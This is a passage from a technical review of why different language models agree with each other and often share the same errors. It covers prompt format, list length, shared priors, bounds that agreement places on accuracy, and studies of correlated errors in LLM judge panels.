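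The results also show that a structured format doesn't always make models say less. GPT-5.4 gave 22.1 facts per entity with the free Schema.org prompt, close to the 25.0 it gave with the GPTKB prompt, and dropped to 7.7 only when the prompt fixed the list of relations. With Wikidata's vocabulary, the free prompt was enough to cut GPT-5.4's answers to 14.4 facts, while DeepSeek's grew to 178. Restricting which facts counted shortened the answers most reliably. Prompt C in the drug experiment had no such restriction, since its format had room for any number of drugs, so the format's effect on length there is a guess.

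Giordano and Razniewski also tested list length more directly, by changing only the number of facts the prompt asked for. When they asked GPT-5.4 for more, its answers grew from 11.4 to 23.8 facts per entity. Recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4%, and precision fell from 65.9% to between 52% and 55%. F1 still rose from 0.315 to 0.367, so the longer answers scored better despite containing a larger share of unverified facts, as the 60-drug lists did in the example.

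Longer answers raise F1 only if enough of the added facts are correct. Across the 20 models in the main ranking, the number of facts per entity had almost no correlation with F1 (0.06), because some models give long answers full of unsupported facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek for more facts, its F1 also showed no consistent trend, because its precision dropped sharply.

### Why short lists alone do not make models agree

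List length explains the rise in agreement between models less well than it explains the fall in agreement with the knowledge base. Neither list in this comparison has a fixed length, so the maximum possible score does not fall when both models shorten their answers. But shorter lists would agree less if the models chose drugs at random. Two models that each picked $n$ drugs at random from the same pool of $M$ drugs would share $n^2/M$ drugs on average, giving an expected Dice score of $n/M$. With a pool of 200, the expected score is 0.30 for two 60-drug lists and 0.025 for two 5-drug lists.

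In the example, the two models' 60-drug lists shared 20 drugs, barely more than the 18 expected by chance. Their 5-drug lists shared four, when chance would produce about one shared drug in every eight pairs of lists. The short lists agree only because both models put nearly the same drugs first. If models rank the best-known treatments in a similar order and differ mainly in what they add afterwards, cutting the lists short removes most of their disagreement, even if neither model's ranking changes.

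Unequal lengths may also have kept agreement low under prompt A. If one model lists 10 codes and another lists 50, their score cannot exceed 0.33, even if the longer list contains every code in the shorter one. The highest score between any two models under prompt A was 0.32. Under prompt C, Perplexity-R1 and Perplexity-Sonar scored 0.85, which requires the shorter list to have been, on average, at least 73% as long as the longer. Prompt C may have raised agreement partly by leading the models to give similar numbers of drugs.

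Equal lengths would only have made a score of 0.85 possible. To reach it, the two models also had to output mostly the same drugs out of the many that the reference lists for a typical disease in the sample. This may be because those drugs are the standard treatments or because the models share a prior.

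## Why would a more explicit prompt make different models give the same answer?

A more explicit prompt can raise agreement between models in at least four ways. The models may start answering the same question, they may have fewer answers to choose from, the format may encourage short, typical answers, or each model may put more probability on an answer that the others also favour. These mechanisms affect accuracy differently, so an evaluator can't tell from a rise in agreement alone whether the new prompt is better.

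### The models start answering the same question

Two models can disagree because they interpret a vague question differently. Given a disease code and a request for "the ATC code", one might list the usual first-choice drugs and another might list every drug doctors ever prescribe for it. A prompt that specifies which interpretation to use removes this kind of disagreement. Accuracy should also rise if the reference uses the same interpretation, but it can fall otherwise. For example, a prompt that asks only for approved drugs would lower recall against a reference that also lists unapproved uses.

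*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how personal information affects a model's reasoning, shows how much definitions can matter. The researchers used language models to label each step of reasoning with the value behind it, such as "security and stability". The labelling models disagreed more often than not, so the researchers refined the definitions over 78 rounds. In each round, three models labelled 100 samples of reasoning. If two of them agreed on less than 70% of the labels, a language model examined the disagreements and rewrote the definitions, replacing abstract phrases such as "social harmony" with concrete cues such as particular verbs. The researchers then compared the old and new definitions on reasoning from 500 questions.

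| Pair of models | Agreement, original definitions | Agreement, refined definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B Safeguard | 48% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B Safeguard | 39% | 75% |

The refined definitions raised average agreement from 40% to 77%. (The paper's main text gives the new average as above 83%, which does not match its detailed results.) But the procedure kept changing the definitions until the models agreed, so the rise is not evidence that the labels became more accurate. One of the researchers checked 100 of Qwen's labels and accepted 95. This suggests the labels fit the new definitions, but those definitions may no longer describe the same values as the original ones.

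Another check by Fang and colleagues raises doubts about whether the models relied on the definitions at all. They replaced the refined definitions with supposedly equivalent ones, and each model kept 80% to 89% of its labels. But the two versions printed in the appendix are very different. The first defines "practical values" as concrete, organised tasks, and the second defines them as verdicts about right and wrong. If the models received those definitions, they must have relied heavily on the category names or something else the two versions shared.

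In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) kept the labels fixed and changed the prompt's wording. Two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read 1,500 hospital discharge summaries and filled in 17 items, such as whether the patient had a cognitive impairment. The permitted answers were "yes", "no" and "not documented". One prompt described the task in prose, another required supporting quotations before each answer, and a third asked a separate question about each item. Murin later merged "no" and "not documented" into one label and recalculated the agreement. The table gives the median Cohen's kappa between the two models.

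| Prompt | Kappa with three labels | Kappa with two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Quotations first | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Questionnaire | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The prompt's wording affected how often models agreed when they had three labels to choose from, but made almost no difference when they had two. The models evidently had trouble telling an explicit "no" from silence. When Murin compared different prompts on the smaller model, 69% of the disagreements were between those two labels and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". More explicit wording seems to help models agree mainly where they would otherwise have to guess what a label means.

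The questionnaire may also have scored higher because an automated procedure had already rewritten that prompt to reduce its disagreements with the other two. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show which prompt was most accurate.

A vague prompt does not always cause disagreement. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), a model's solutions were 2.79 times as inconsistent on underspecified programming tasks as on fully specified ones. But on 50% to 73% of the underspecified tasks from one benchmark, all ten of a model's programs still behaved identically. If several models likewise use the same interpretation, they will agree even under the vague prompt, and an evaluator will have no sign that the question was ambiguous.

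In the drug experiment, prompt C probably raised agreement partly by making the question clearer, since it was the only prompt that named the disease and asked for treatments. Its high success rate fits this explanation.

### The models have fewer answers to choose from

Models that guess will match more often when there are fewer possible answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give a formula for this in multiple-choice tests. Suppose two models are right with probabilities $c_1$ and $c_2$, independently of each other, and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other options. With $n$ options, they agree with probability

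$$c_1 c_2 + \frac{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}{n-1}$$

Two models that are each right half the time will agree on about 26% of questions with 47 options, 33% with four and 50% with two, even though their accuracy stays the same. In practice, a shorter list should also make guesses more accurate, as long as it still contains the right answer. If it leaves out the right answer, agreement can rise while accuracy falls to zero.

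But a fixed list of options does not guarantee much agreement. In the discharge-summary study, the models also had to choose the main reason for each admission from 47 options. Given the same prompt, the two sizes of GPT-5.4 chose different reasons for 46% to 48% of the patients.

Narrowing a question can reduce agreement. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked language models to name one member of everyday categories such as trees and tools. When asked to "Name a fruit", 44 models gave only four different answers. When asked to "Name an unusual fruit", they gave 12, and the most common, durian, made up 44% of the answers. Fewer fruits fit the second prompt, but it excludes apple, which most models would otherwise give.

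### The format favours short, typical answers

Requiring a particular format can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. In the census, models that had to name a painter in one word chose Picasso 59% of the time. Without the limit, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh, probably because people usually give his full name.

When a prompt asks for a list of drugs, a demanding format might lead a model to list only the standard treatments, which would lower recall but not precision. Typical answers are also more likely to be wrong when the question is unusual. For example, lisinopril is a standard drug for high blood pressure, but doctors avoid it in pregnancy, so a model that always names it will be wrong about pregnant patients.

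*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) provides the best evidence on format. It repeated 31 prompts from an earlier version of the census, but replaced "Reply with one word only" with a request for one word in JSON. When the prompt was "Pick a word", the share of "serendipity" answers rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Both versions asked for a single word, so shorter answers cannot explain the change.

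Across all 31 prompts, the effect was smaller. Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were given the other models' answers, and the average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so a typical answer became about 16% more likely among the other models. Only six of the 44 models individually changed by a statistically significant amount, but all six moved towards the common answers.

The effect also depended on the format. XML made answers more alike about as much as JSON did, YAML and CSV had no clear effect overall, and square brackets around the answer made the models' choices more varied. Parikh suspects that training is the main cause, because developers teach models to use JSON and XML when calling other software. Forcing the models to produce valid JSON, instead of just asking for it, added almost nothing to the effect.

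This experiment shows that JSON can raise agreement, but not how it affects accuracy, because the prompts had no wrong answers. Still, Yao and colleagues may have raised agreement partly by switching to JSON in prompt C, regardless of the disease information in the prompt.

### Each model puts more probability on a shared favourite

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and usually draws its reply from that distribution. Let $p_1(a)$ and $p_2(a)$ be the probabilities that two models give answer $a$ to a particular question, and let $t$ be the true answer. If the models answer separately, then

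$$\text{Agreement} = \sum_a p_1(a)\,p_2(a) \qquad \text{Accuracy of model } i = p_i(t)$$

Goel and colleagues measure how often two models agree by averaging the same sum over questions. The sum doesn't depend on which answer is true, so a popular error adds as much to agreement as the true answer would if the models gave it the same probabilities.

Suppose that under a vague prompt, two models each give the correct answer with probability 0.40, the same popular wrong answer with probability 0.35, and otherwise answers they do not share. They agree with probability 0.40² + 0.35² ≈ 0.28. The table compares this with two possible effects of a more detailed prompt.

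| Prompt | Probability of truth (accuracy) | Probability of popular error | Agreement | Share of agreement that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 43% |
| Detailed, favours the error | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 93% |
| Detailed, favours the truth | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 7% |

The two detailed prompts produce the same agreement between models, although accuracy halves under one and nearly doubles under the other. In practice, extra detail can either raise or lower accuracy. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), for instance, the average scores of 20 models rose as the prompts became more specific, then dropped at the most specific level.

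The simplest way for probabilities to change is sharpening, in which the most probable answer becomes more probable and the others become less so. Sharpening alone could not produce the second row of the table, because the correct answer was the most probable one under the vague prompt. The added detail would also have to make the wrong answer more probable than the correct one.

But sharpening lowers average accuracy if both models already favor the same wrong answer on most questions. Suppose that on 80 out of 100 questions, both models give the same wrong answer with probability 0.40 and the right answer with probability 0.35, and that on the other 20 these probabilities are reversed. Their average accuracy is 0.36. If sharpening makes each model always give its most likely answer, agreement rises to 1 and accuracy falls to 0.20.

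Sharpening raises agreement only if the models share a prior that makes the same answer most probable in each. If one model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and a second model does the opposite, they agree 48% of the time. If each then always gives its most probable answer, they never agree.

The census suggests that shared priors are common and strong. Its latest version covers 105 models and 96 categories, and in 28 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% of people in an older psychological study. Any tree would have been correct, so this agreement cannot come from knowing the right answer. Models that did not give the most common answer often shared a second choice. Of the answers to "Name an inventor" other than Edison, 95% were Tesla.

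Parikh also found that several open models already favored the census's most common answer before they were trained to follow instructions. They ranked it first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. Instruction training then made the models give that answer more often. In OLMo 3.1 32B, for example, the share of replies that matched it rose from 23% to 54% after the first stage of this training.

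A prompt can raise agreement between models by making each model's answers less varied, or by making a model switch to an answer that others prefer. In the JSON experiment, switching seems to have mattered more, since the variety of each model's own answers barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, named mango in all 20 ordinary replies and apple, the more common answer among models, in all 20 JSON replies.

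In the opposite direction, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as a colour in ordinary replies but always did in JSON. But across the whole group, the most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. JSON mostly strengthened preferences that were already widespread, so its effect on accuracy in factual questions would probably depend on whether the popular answers were right.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of reduced variety in *The Price of Format*. They studied chat templates, the standard text that software places around a user's message to mark who is speaking. They tested five small models on nine tasks, such as writing stories and inventing news, with and without the template. The template made answers less diverse in 41 of the 45 comparisons, even though the instruction was the same. It also made the first words of the reply more predictable, which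 may commit a model early to one kind of answer.

Yun and colleagues compared each model only with itself, but a model's agreement with itself limits how often it can agree with other models. If $S_i = \sum_a p_i(a)^2$ is the probability that model $i$ gives the same answer twice, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the agreement between two models is at most $\sqrt{S_1 S_2}$. This bound also holds for averages over many questions. In the study of value labels, Qwen repeated 91% of its own labels and Claude repeated 87%, so the two could not have agreed on more than 89%. They agreed on 80%, which leaves little room for improvement.

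### What agreement implies about accuracy

An evaluator can learn more about models' accuracy from their disagreement than from their agreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be entirely right, but if they agree completely, any score is still possible.

This can be made exact for questions with a single right answer. Suppose two models answer $N$ questions, and the first gets $C_1$ right and the second $C_2$. Let $B$ be the number that both get right. Adding $C_1$ and $C_2$ counts those $B$ questions twice and every other question at most once, so $C_1 + C_2 \le N + B$. The models must also agree on every question that they both get right, so $B$ is at most the number of questions on which they agree. Dividing by $N$ gives

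$$\text{Accuracy}_1 + \text{Accuracy}_2 \;\le\; 1 + \text{Agreement}$$

The proof holds even if the models' errors are correlated. If two models agree on 28% of questions, their average accuracy cannot exceed 64%. If a more explicit prompt raises their agreement to 60%, that limit rises to 80%, but agreement still doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. Two models that agree on every question could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

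High agreement between two models guarantees that they are about equally accurate. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of questions on which they disagree.

These limits do not apply to questions with several right answers. Two models that name different painters can both be right.

### The same limits for lists

Similar limits apply to lists of drugs if the evaluator measures overlap by Jaccard similarity. To prove this, we put all drugs in one random order and pick from each list the drug that comes first, so that each list becomes a single answer. For any two lists, the first drug in that order that appears on either list is equally likely to be any of the distinct drugs on them. The two picks match exactly when that drug is on both lists, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity.

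If the pick from the reference list serves as the right answer, the earlier results carry over. Write $J_{12}$ for the Jaccard similarity between two models' lists, and $J_{1K}$ and $J_{2K}$ for their similarities to the reference $K$. Then

$$J_{1K} + J_{2K} \le 1 + J_{12} \qquad |J_{1K} - J_{2K}| \le 1 - J_{12}$$

Both are forms of the triangle inequality for Jaccard distance, which is one minus Jaccard similarity. By this inequality, the distance between two lists is at most the sum of their distances to a third. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) gives two short algebraic proofs.

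One minus the Dice coefficient does not satisfy this rule. For the lists {amlodipine}, {losartan} and {amlodipine, losartan}, the distance between the first two is 1, but each is only 1/3 from the third. An evaluator should therefore convert Dice scores to Jaccard before using these limits.

In the drug experiment, Perplexity-R1 and Perplexity-Sonar had an average Dice score of 0.85 with each other under prompt C. That corresponds to an average Jaccard similarity of at least 0.74, so however accurate the two models' lists were, their average Jaccard similarities to the reference could differ by at most 0.26.

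The limit on the sum had no practical effect in the experiment. Even if two models had shared no drugs, their average similarity to the reference could have been as high as 0.5, and no model's Dice score against it exceeded 0.14. Low agreement therefore did not force the low scores under prompt A, and the scores could have risen substantially when agreement was higher.

The limit set by repeated answers also applies to lists. If two runs of the same prompt on the same model had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.3, and a second model varied just as much, the average similarity between the two models could not exceed 0.3. The drug experiment lacked the repeated runs that would have given this limit for each pair of models and each prompt.

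## How often do different models share the same errors?

Yao and colleagues did not check whether the drugs their models agreed on were wrong answers. Other researchers have used questions with an answer key and found that models from different companies make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict, although the size of the effect varies widely from test to test.

### Error rates and error correlation

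Two models can accept the same false claim because both make many errors, or because their errors fall on the same claims. The false-agreement formula has one term for each cause. The first is the rate that independent errors would produce, and the second is the covariance of the two models' errors, which equals the error correlation $\rho$ times their standard deviations:

$$\text{False agreement} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

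In the earlier example, with error rates of 10% and 5%, each 0.1 of correlation adds about 0.65 percentage points to the rate at which both models err. The correlation cannot exceed 0.69, the value at which the weaker model makes every mistake the better one makes. The table compares this pair with two less accurate pairs.

| Error rates | False agreement, independent errors | False agreement, correlation of 0.3 | Share due to correlation |
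|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 20% and 10% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 64% |
| 40% and 30% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 36% |

Correlation matters most when the models are accurate, because accurate models would rarely be wrong together by chance. The table also shows that false agreement can rise without any change in correlation. For example, if a new prompt doubled the error rates of the first pair, their false agreement would more than double.

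Gorbett and colleagues found that false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims when they judged claims by reading the models' internal activations instead of their written answers. The error correlation did not fall (it was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for activations), so the whole improvement came from lower error rates.

When a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore separately measures how often both models are wrong and, when they are, how often they give the same wrong answer. If both are wrong on 2.5% of questions and match on 60% of those, they share a wrong answer on 1.5% of all questions.

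### Shared wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It used existing answers from two public leaderboards and measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions), the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

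The researchers then used a regression to see which pairs matched most. On Hugging Face, other factors held equal, models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On HELM, the effect of a shared company was only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a larger effect there. By the regression's coefficients, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with 5.0 points on Hugging Face.

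Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even when they look different. But accurate models get most ordinary questions right, so the questions they still miss may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Two such models could give the same answers to these questions without being more alike in general.

An earlier study, Bradley's *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), supports this suspicion about answer keys. It analysed 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong, and for six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but they show that the key can be at fault when nearly all models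 choose the same "wrong" answer.

Every pair of models in Bradley's study matched more often than chance, by a median of 13 standard deviations. This is strong evidence that the effect exists, but not that it is large. Both models in a typical pair got about 4,600 of the same questions wrong, so 13 standard deviations is only about six percentage points above chance. Kim and colleagues found a gap of about 30 points on what appears to be the same test. The two studies covered different models and may have collected the answers differently, so we can't assume either figure is typical of language models in general.

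A preference for a particular letter, such as C, could explain some of the matching answers on multiple-choice tests. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that letter preference was the largest pattern in their errors beyond overall skill. But this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably explains little of the agreement between stronger models.

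Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The models' errors were again strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models. This figure is harder to interpret because the researchers calculated the errors by subtracting the same human rating from each model's rating. Any mistake in the human rating therefore appears in every model's error and raises the correlation.

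Forecasting studies have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some of this correlation must come from events nobody could have predicted. Two forecasters who give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, for example, would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, although neither has made a mistake.

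### When a whole panel is wrong

An evaluator who asks more than two models might expect shared errors to disappear quickly, because four independent models that are each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong together on only one question in 10,000. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for what happens when errors are correlated. Let $q$ be the models' average error rate and $s$ the probability that a wrong answer is the one most popular wrong answer. Liu assumes that questions vary in difficulty according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, which is chosen so that any two models have error correlation $\rho$. Then the probability that all $M$ models give the same wrong answer is

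$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{qk + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The product is the probability that all the models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all choose the popular wrong answer. For two models, the product simplifies to $q^2 + \rho q(1-q)$, which is the false-agreement formula with equal error rates. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families. At that correlation, four models with an error rate of 10% would all be wrong 2.7% of the time, more than 250 times as often as if their errors were independent.

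Liu calls the rate of unanimous wrong answers the shared-error floor, because no method that uses only agreement can detect these errors. He measured it for a panel of four models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Unanimously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Competition mathematics | 60 | 0% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 0.4% |
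| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 1,319 | 1.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 674 | 4.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate science | 198 | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Many subjects | 1,000 | 14.3% |

Liu concludes that the floor is near zero in mathematics and higher in science. The results only partly support this, since the panel was unanimously wrong more often on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. The samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) of 0% to 6.0% for the AIME questions and 1.4% to 6.5% for GPQA, so the two could have the same floor. The MMLU-Pro figure is clearly higher, which Liu attributes to the fixed list of options making wrong answers more likely to coincide.

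The floor can make unanimous answers look safer than they are, because it counts all the questions, including those on which the panel disagreed. For a user who accepts only unanimous answers, the error rate was 0.5% on MATH-500, but 23% on GPQA and 30% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA rate is so high because the four models rarely agreed, and six of their roughly 26 unanimous answers were marked wrong.

Liu read all six. Two were correct answers that the grading program had rejected because of their wording. In the third, the models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ/mol, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ/g. Liu counts this as a shared error because all the models used the same unit convention, but a chemist might not. That leaves three clear errors, including a physics problem in which all four models made the same modelling assumption and calculated that a particle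 made 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. The panel's accuracy was also surprisingly low, at 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro, so the grader may have rejected other correct answers.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes closer to the drug experiment because its reference is a curated database of the world's writing systems. The researchers asked four models whether each of 300 scripts had each of ten features. On 172 of the 3,000 questions (5.7%), all four models gave the same answer and it contradicted the database. Because these were yes-or-no questions, models that were wrong on the same question had to give the same wrong answer.

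### Comparisons with human judgement

Several studies compare models with people on tasks that have no factual answer key. These studies use human judgements as the reference, so a model's answer that differs from them may be an error or just a different judgement.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The models were wrong on 32% of the sentence pairs on average, and the mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the false-agreement formula, two typical models would both be wrong on 19% of the sentence pairs, compared with 11% if their errors were independent.

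Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey statistics. For $k$ models with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The nine models therefore gave about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind would not help much, since the formula's value never exceeds $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of these, all nine chose the same wrong label.

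Ambiguous sentence pairs could lead models to share errors, so Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent voters. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. This test does not rule out difficulty altogether, because a sentence pair that is easy for people can still be hard for language models.

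Models from different companies still made correlated errors. The error correlation averaged 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern much like the one in the drug experiment. For each of 100 excerpts from online mathematics lessons, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 chose one of six labels for why the student had gone wrong. The models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human reference at 0.52 to 0.60. A majority vote of the three models did no better than the best single model.

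The models shared a bias towards the label "conceptual gap", which means that the student has misunderstood the underlying mathematics. When the reference gave a different label, "conceptual gap" was the models' most common wrong answer. Each model also labelled only 9 or 10 of the 100 excerpts as containing too little evidence for a diagnosis, compared with 21 in the reference. In one excerpt, the recording cut out before the student finished the calculation, but all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

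However, the task was hard for people too. The two researchers who created the reference initially agreed at a kappa of only 0.59, then settled 29 disagreements by discussion. The models matched the final reference about as well as the two researchers had initially matched each other. Some of the extra agreement between models may also come from the procedure. Each model labelled every excerpt three times and the researchers kept the majority label, which removes some random variation, while each person labelled the excerpts only once.

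In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made in 120 web documents for their own purposes, without instructions from the researchers. The highlights came from a platform that one of the authors operates. The researchers then asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences in each document by importance, and kept the top fifth of each ranking.

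In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and model selected 14. Two readers had about 4.1 of these in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of this overlap occurs because both people and models favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. Subtracting the overlap that position and length would produce leaves an excess agreement, as a share of the sentences selected, of 0.040 for two readers, 0.093 for the median pair of models, and 0.203 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. The smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did.

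The size of this gap depends on how the researchers trimmed the lists. They kept each model's highest-ranked sentences but a random selection of readers' highlights, because readers do not rank theirs. When the researchers trimmed the models' lists at random too, the excess agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, still three times the figure for readers. Because there is no correct set of sentences to highlight, the result shows that models have similar preferences, not that they make the same mistakes.

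### What might cause shared errors

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they could all learn a mistake that is common in that text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested part of this idea by training small models on text that contained deliberate errors. The models favored correct answers when the errors were random, because any particular wrong answer was rare, but showed little preference when the errors followed one consistent rule. A mistake that many sources repeat in the same form could therefore be as easy to learn as a fact.

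Nobody knows how much this contributes to shared errors between commercial models, because their developers do not disclose the training text. Nakayashiki and Watanabe planned to include OLMo 3, whose training text is public, but could not find a service that ran it.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They took an untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, tuned it on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, then asked it for metaphors on five other topics. The model strongly favoured certain metaphors, such as time as a river, that were not in the tuning examples. Adding one example of an existing favourite raised its share of the answers to between 48% and 92%. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to learn an implausible metaphor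 like this. This suggests that tuning mostly strengthens preferences the model already has, although it can add new ones through repetition.

Tuning also makes a model's factual errors more consistent. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared ten answers to each of 200 questions from the tuned and untuned versions of Qwen3-14B. The untuned model gave an average of 9.3 distinct answers per question, and the tuned model gave 3.6. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five such pairs of models on more than 22,000 factual questions. After tuning, wrong answers to which the model assigned at least 95% probability were 10 to 35 times as common. When the researchers asked the tuned models those questions ten more times each, the models repeated the same wrong answer every time in 68% of cases.

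These experiments show how tuning could make agreement on errors more likely, because two models can agree reliably only if each gives stable answers. But each model was tested separately. Showing that tuning causes *shared* errors would require checking whether two tuned models give the same wrong answer more often than their untuned versions do. Tuning may also contribute to the gap between models and people, since *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that tuned models matched human behaviour less well than the models they came from.

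Models may also learn errors from each other. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) says that developers already train models on the outputs of strong competitors, but it studied how much training data leaks out in this way, not whether errors spread. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public connection between the two. Training on the same outputs or an undisclosed common base model might explain the match.

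Models might also default to well-known names when they are unsure, which in the drug experiment would mean naming the most famous drugs. The evidence for this is weak. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common on questions about fairly obscure subjects, but they did not report whether the wrong answers were more famous than the right ones. Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that frequency in the training text alone could not predict which answers a model would converge on.

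Tieman and Markou looked for signs of common origins in how models write. They measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' responses together, which depends on how many patterns the responses share, and adjusted for length and character frequency. Across 38 models, pairs whose responses shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was modest (−0.22), and it cannot show which part of training made the models alike.

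### Whether the prompt affects shared errors

None of these studies shows that detailed prompts increase shared error. Most used one prompt throughout. Cohn and colleagues, for example, gave every model a full codebook and 17 worked examples, but never tried a shorter prompt.

In Kohli's study, rewording the prompt or listing the labels in reverse order barely changed the error correlation, which was 0.391 with the original prompt, 0.394 with the reworded one and 0.399 with the reversed labels. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the correlation to 0.456, and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to the trade-off in the drug experiment. But the instruction did not make the question itself more explicit, because it left the input, the definitions and the scope of the answer unchanged.

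Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested whether their models agreed only because they had all received the same instructions. When they paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.4, its choices kept 91% of the agreement it had with itself on a repeated run. When they changed the goal, asking a model to predict which sentences a reader would highlight instead of which were important, only 39% remained. The purpose of the task therefore seems to matter much more than its wording, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of purpose because the new prompt also changed the system message and the form of the answer. Describing what readers do didn't bring the model's choices closer to theirs. Its agreement with actual readers was 0.023 under the new goal and 0.030 under the old one.

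## When does a more detailed prompt raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

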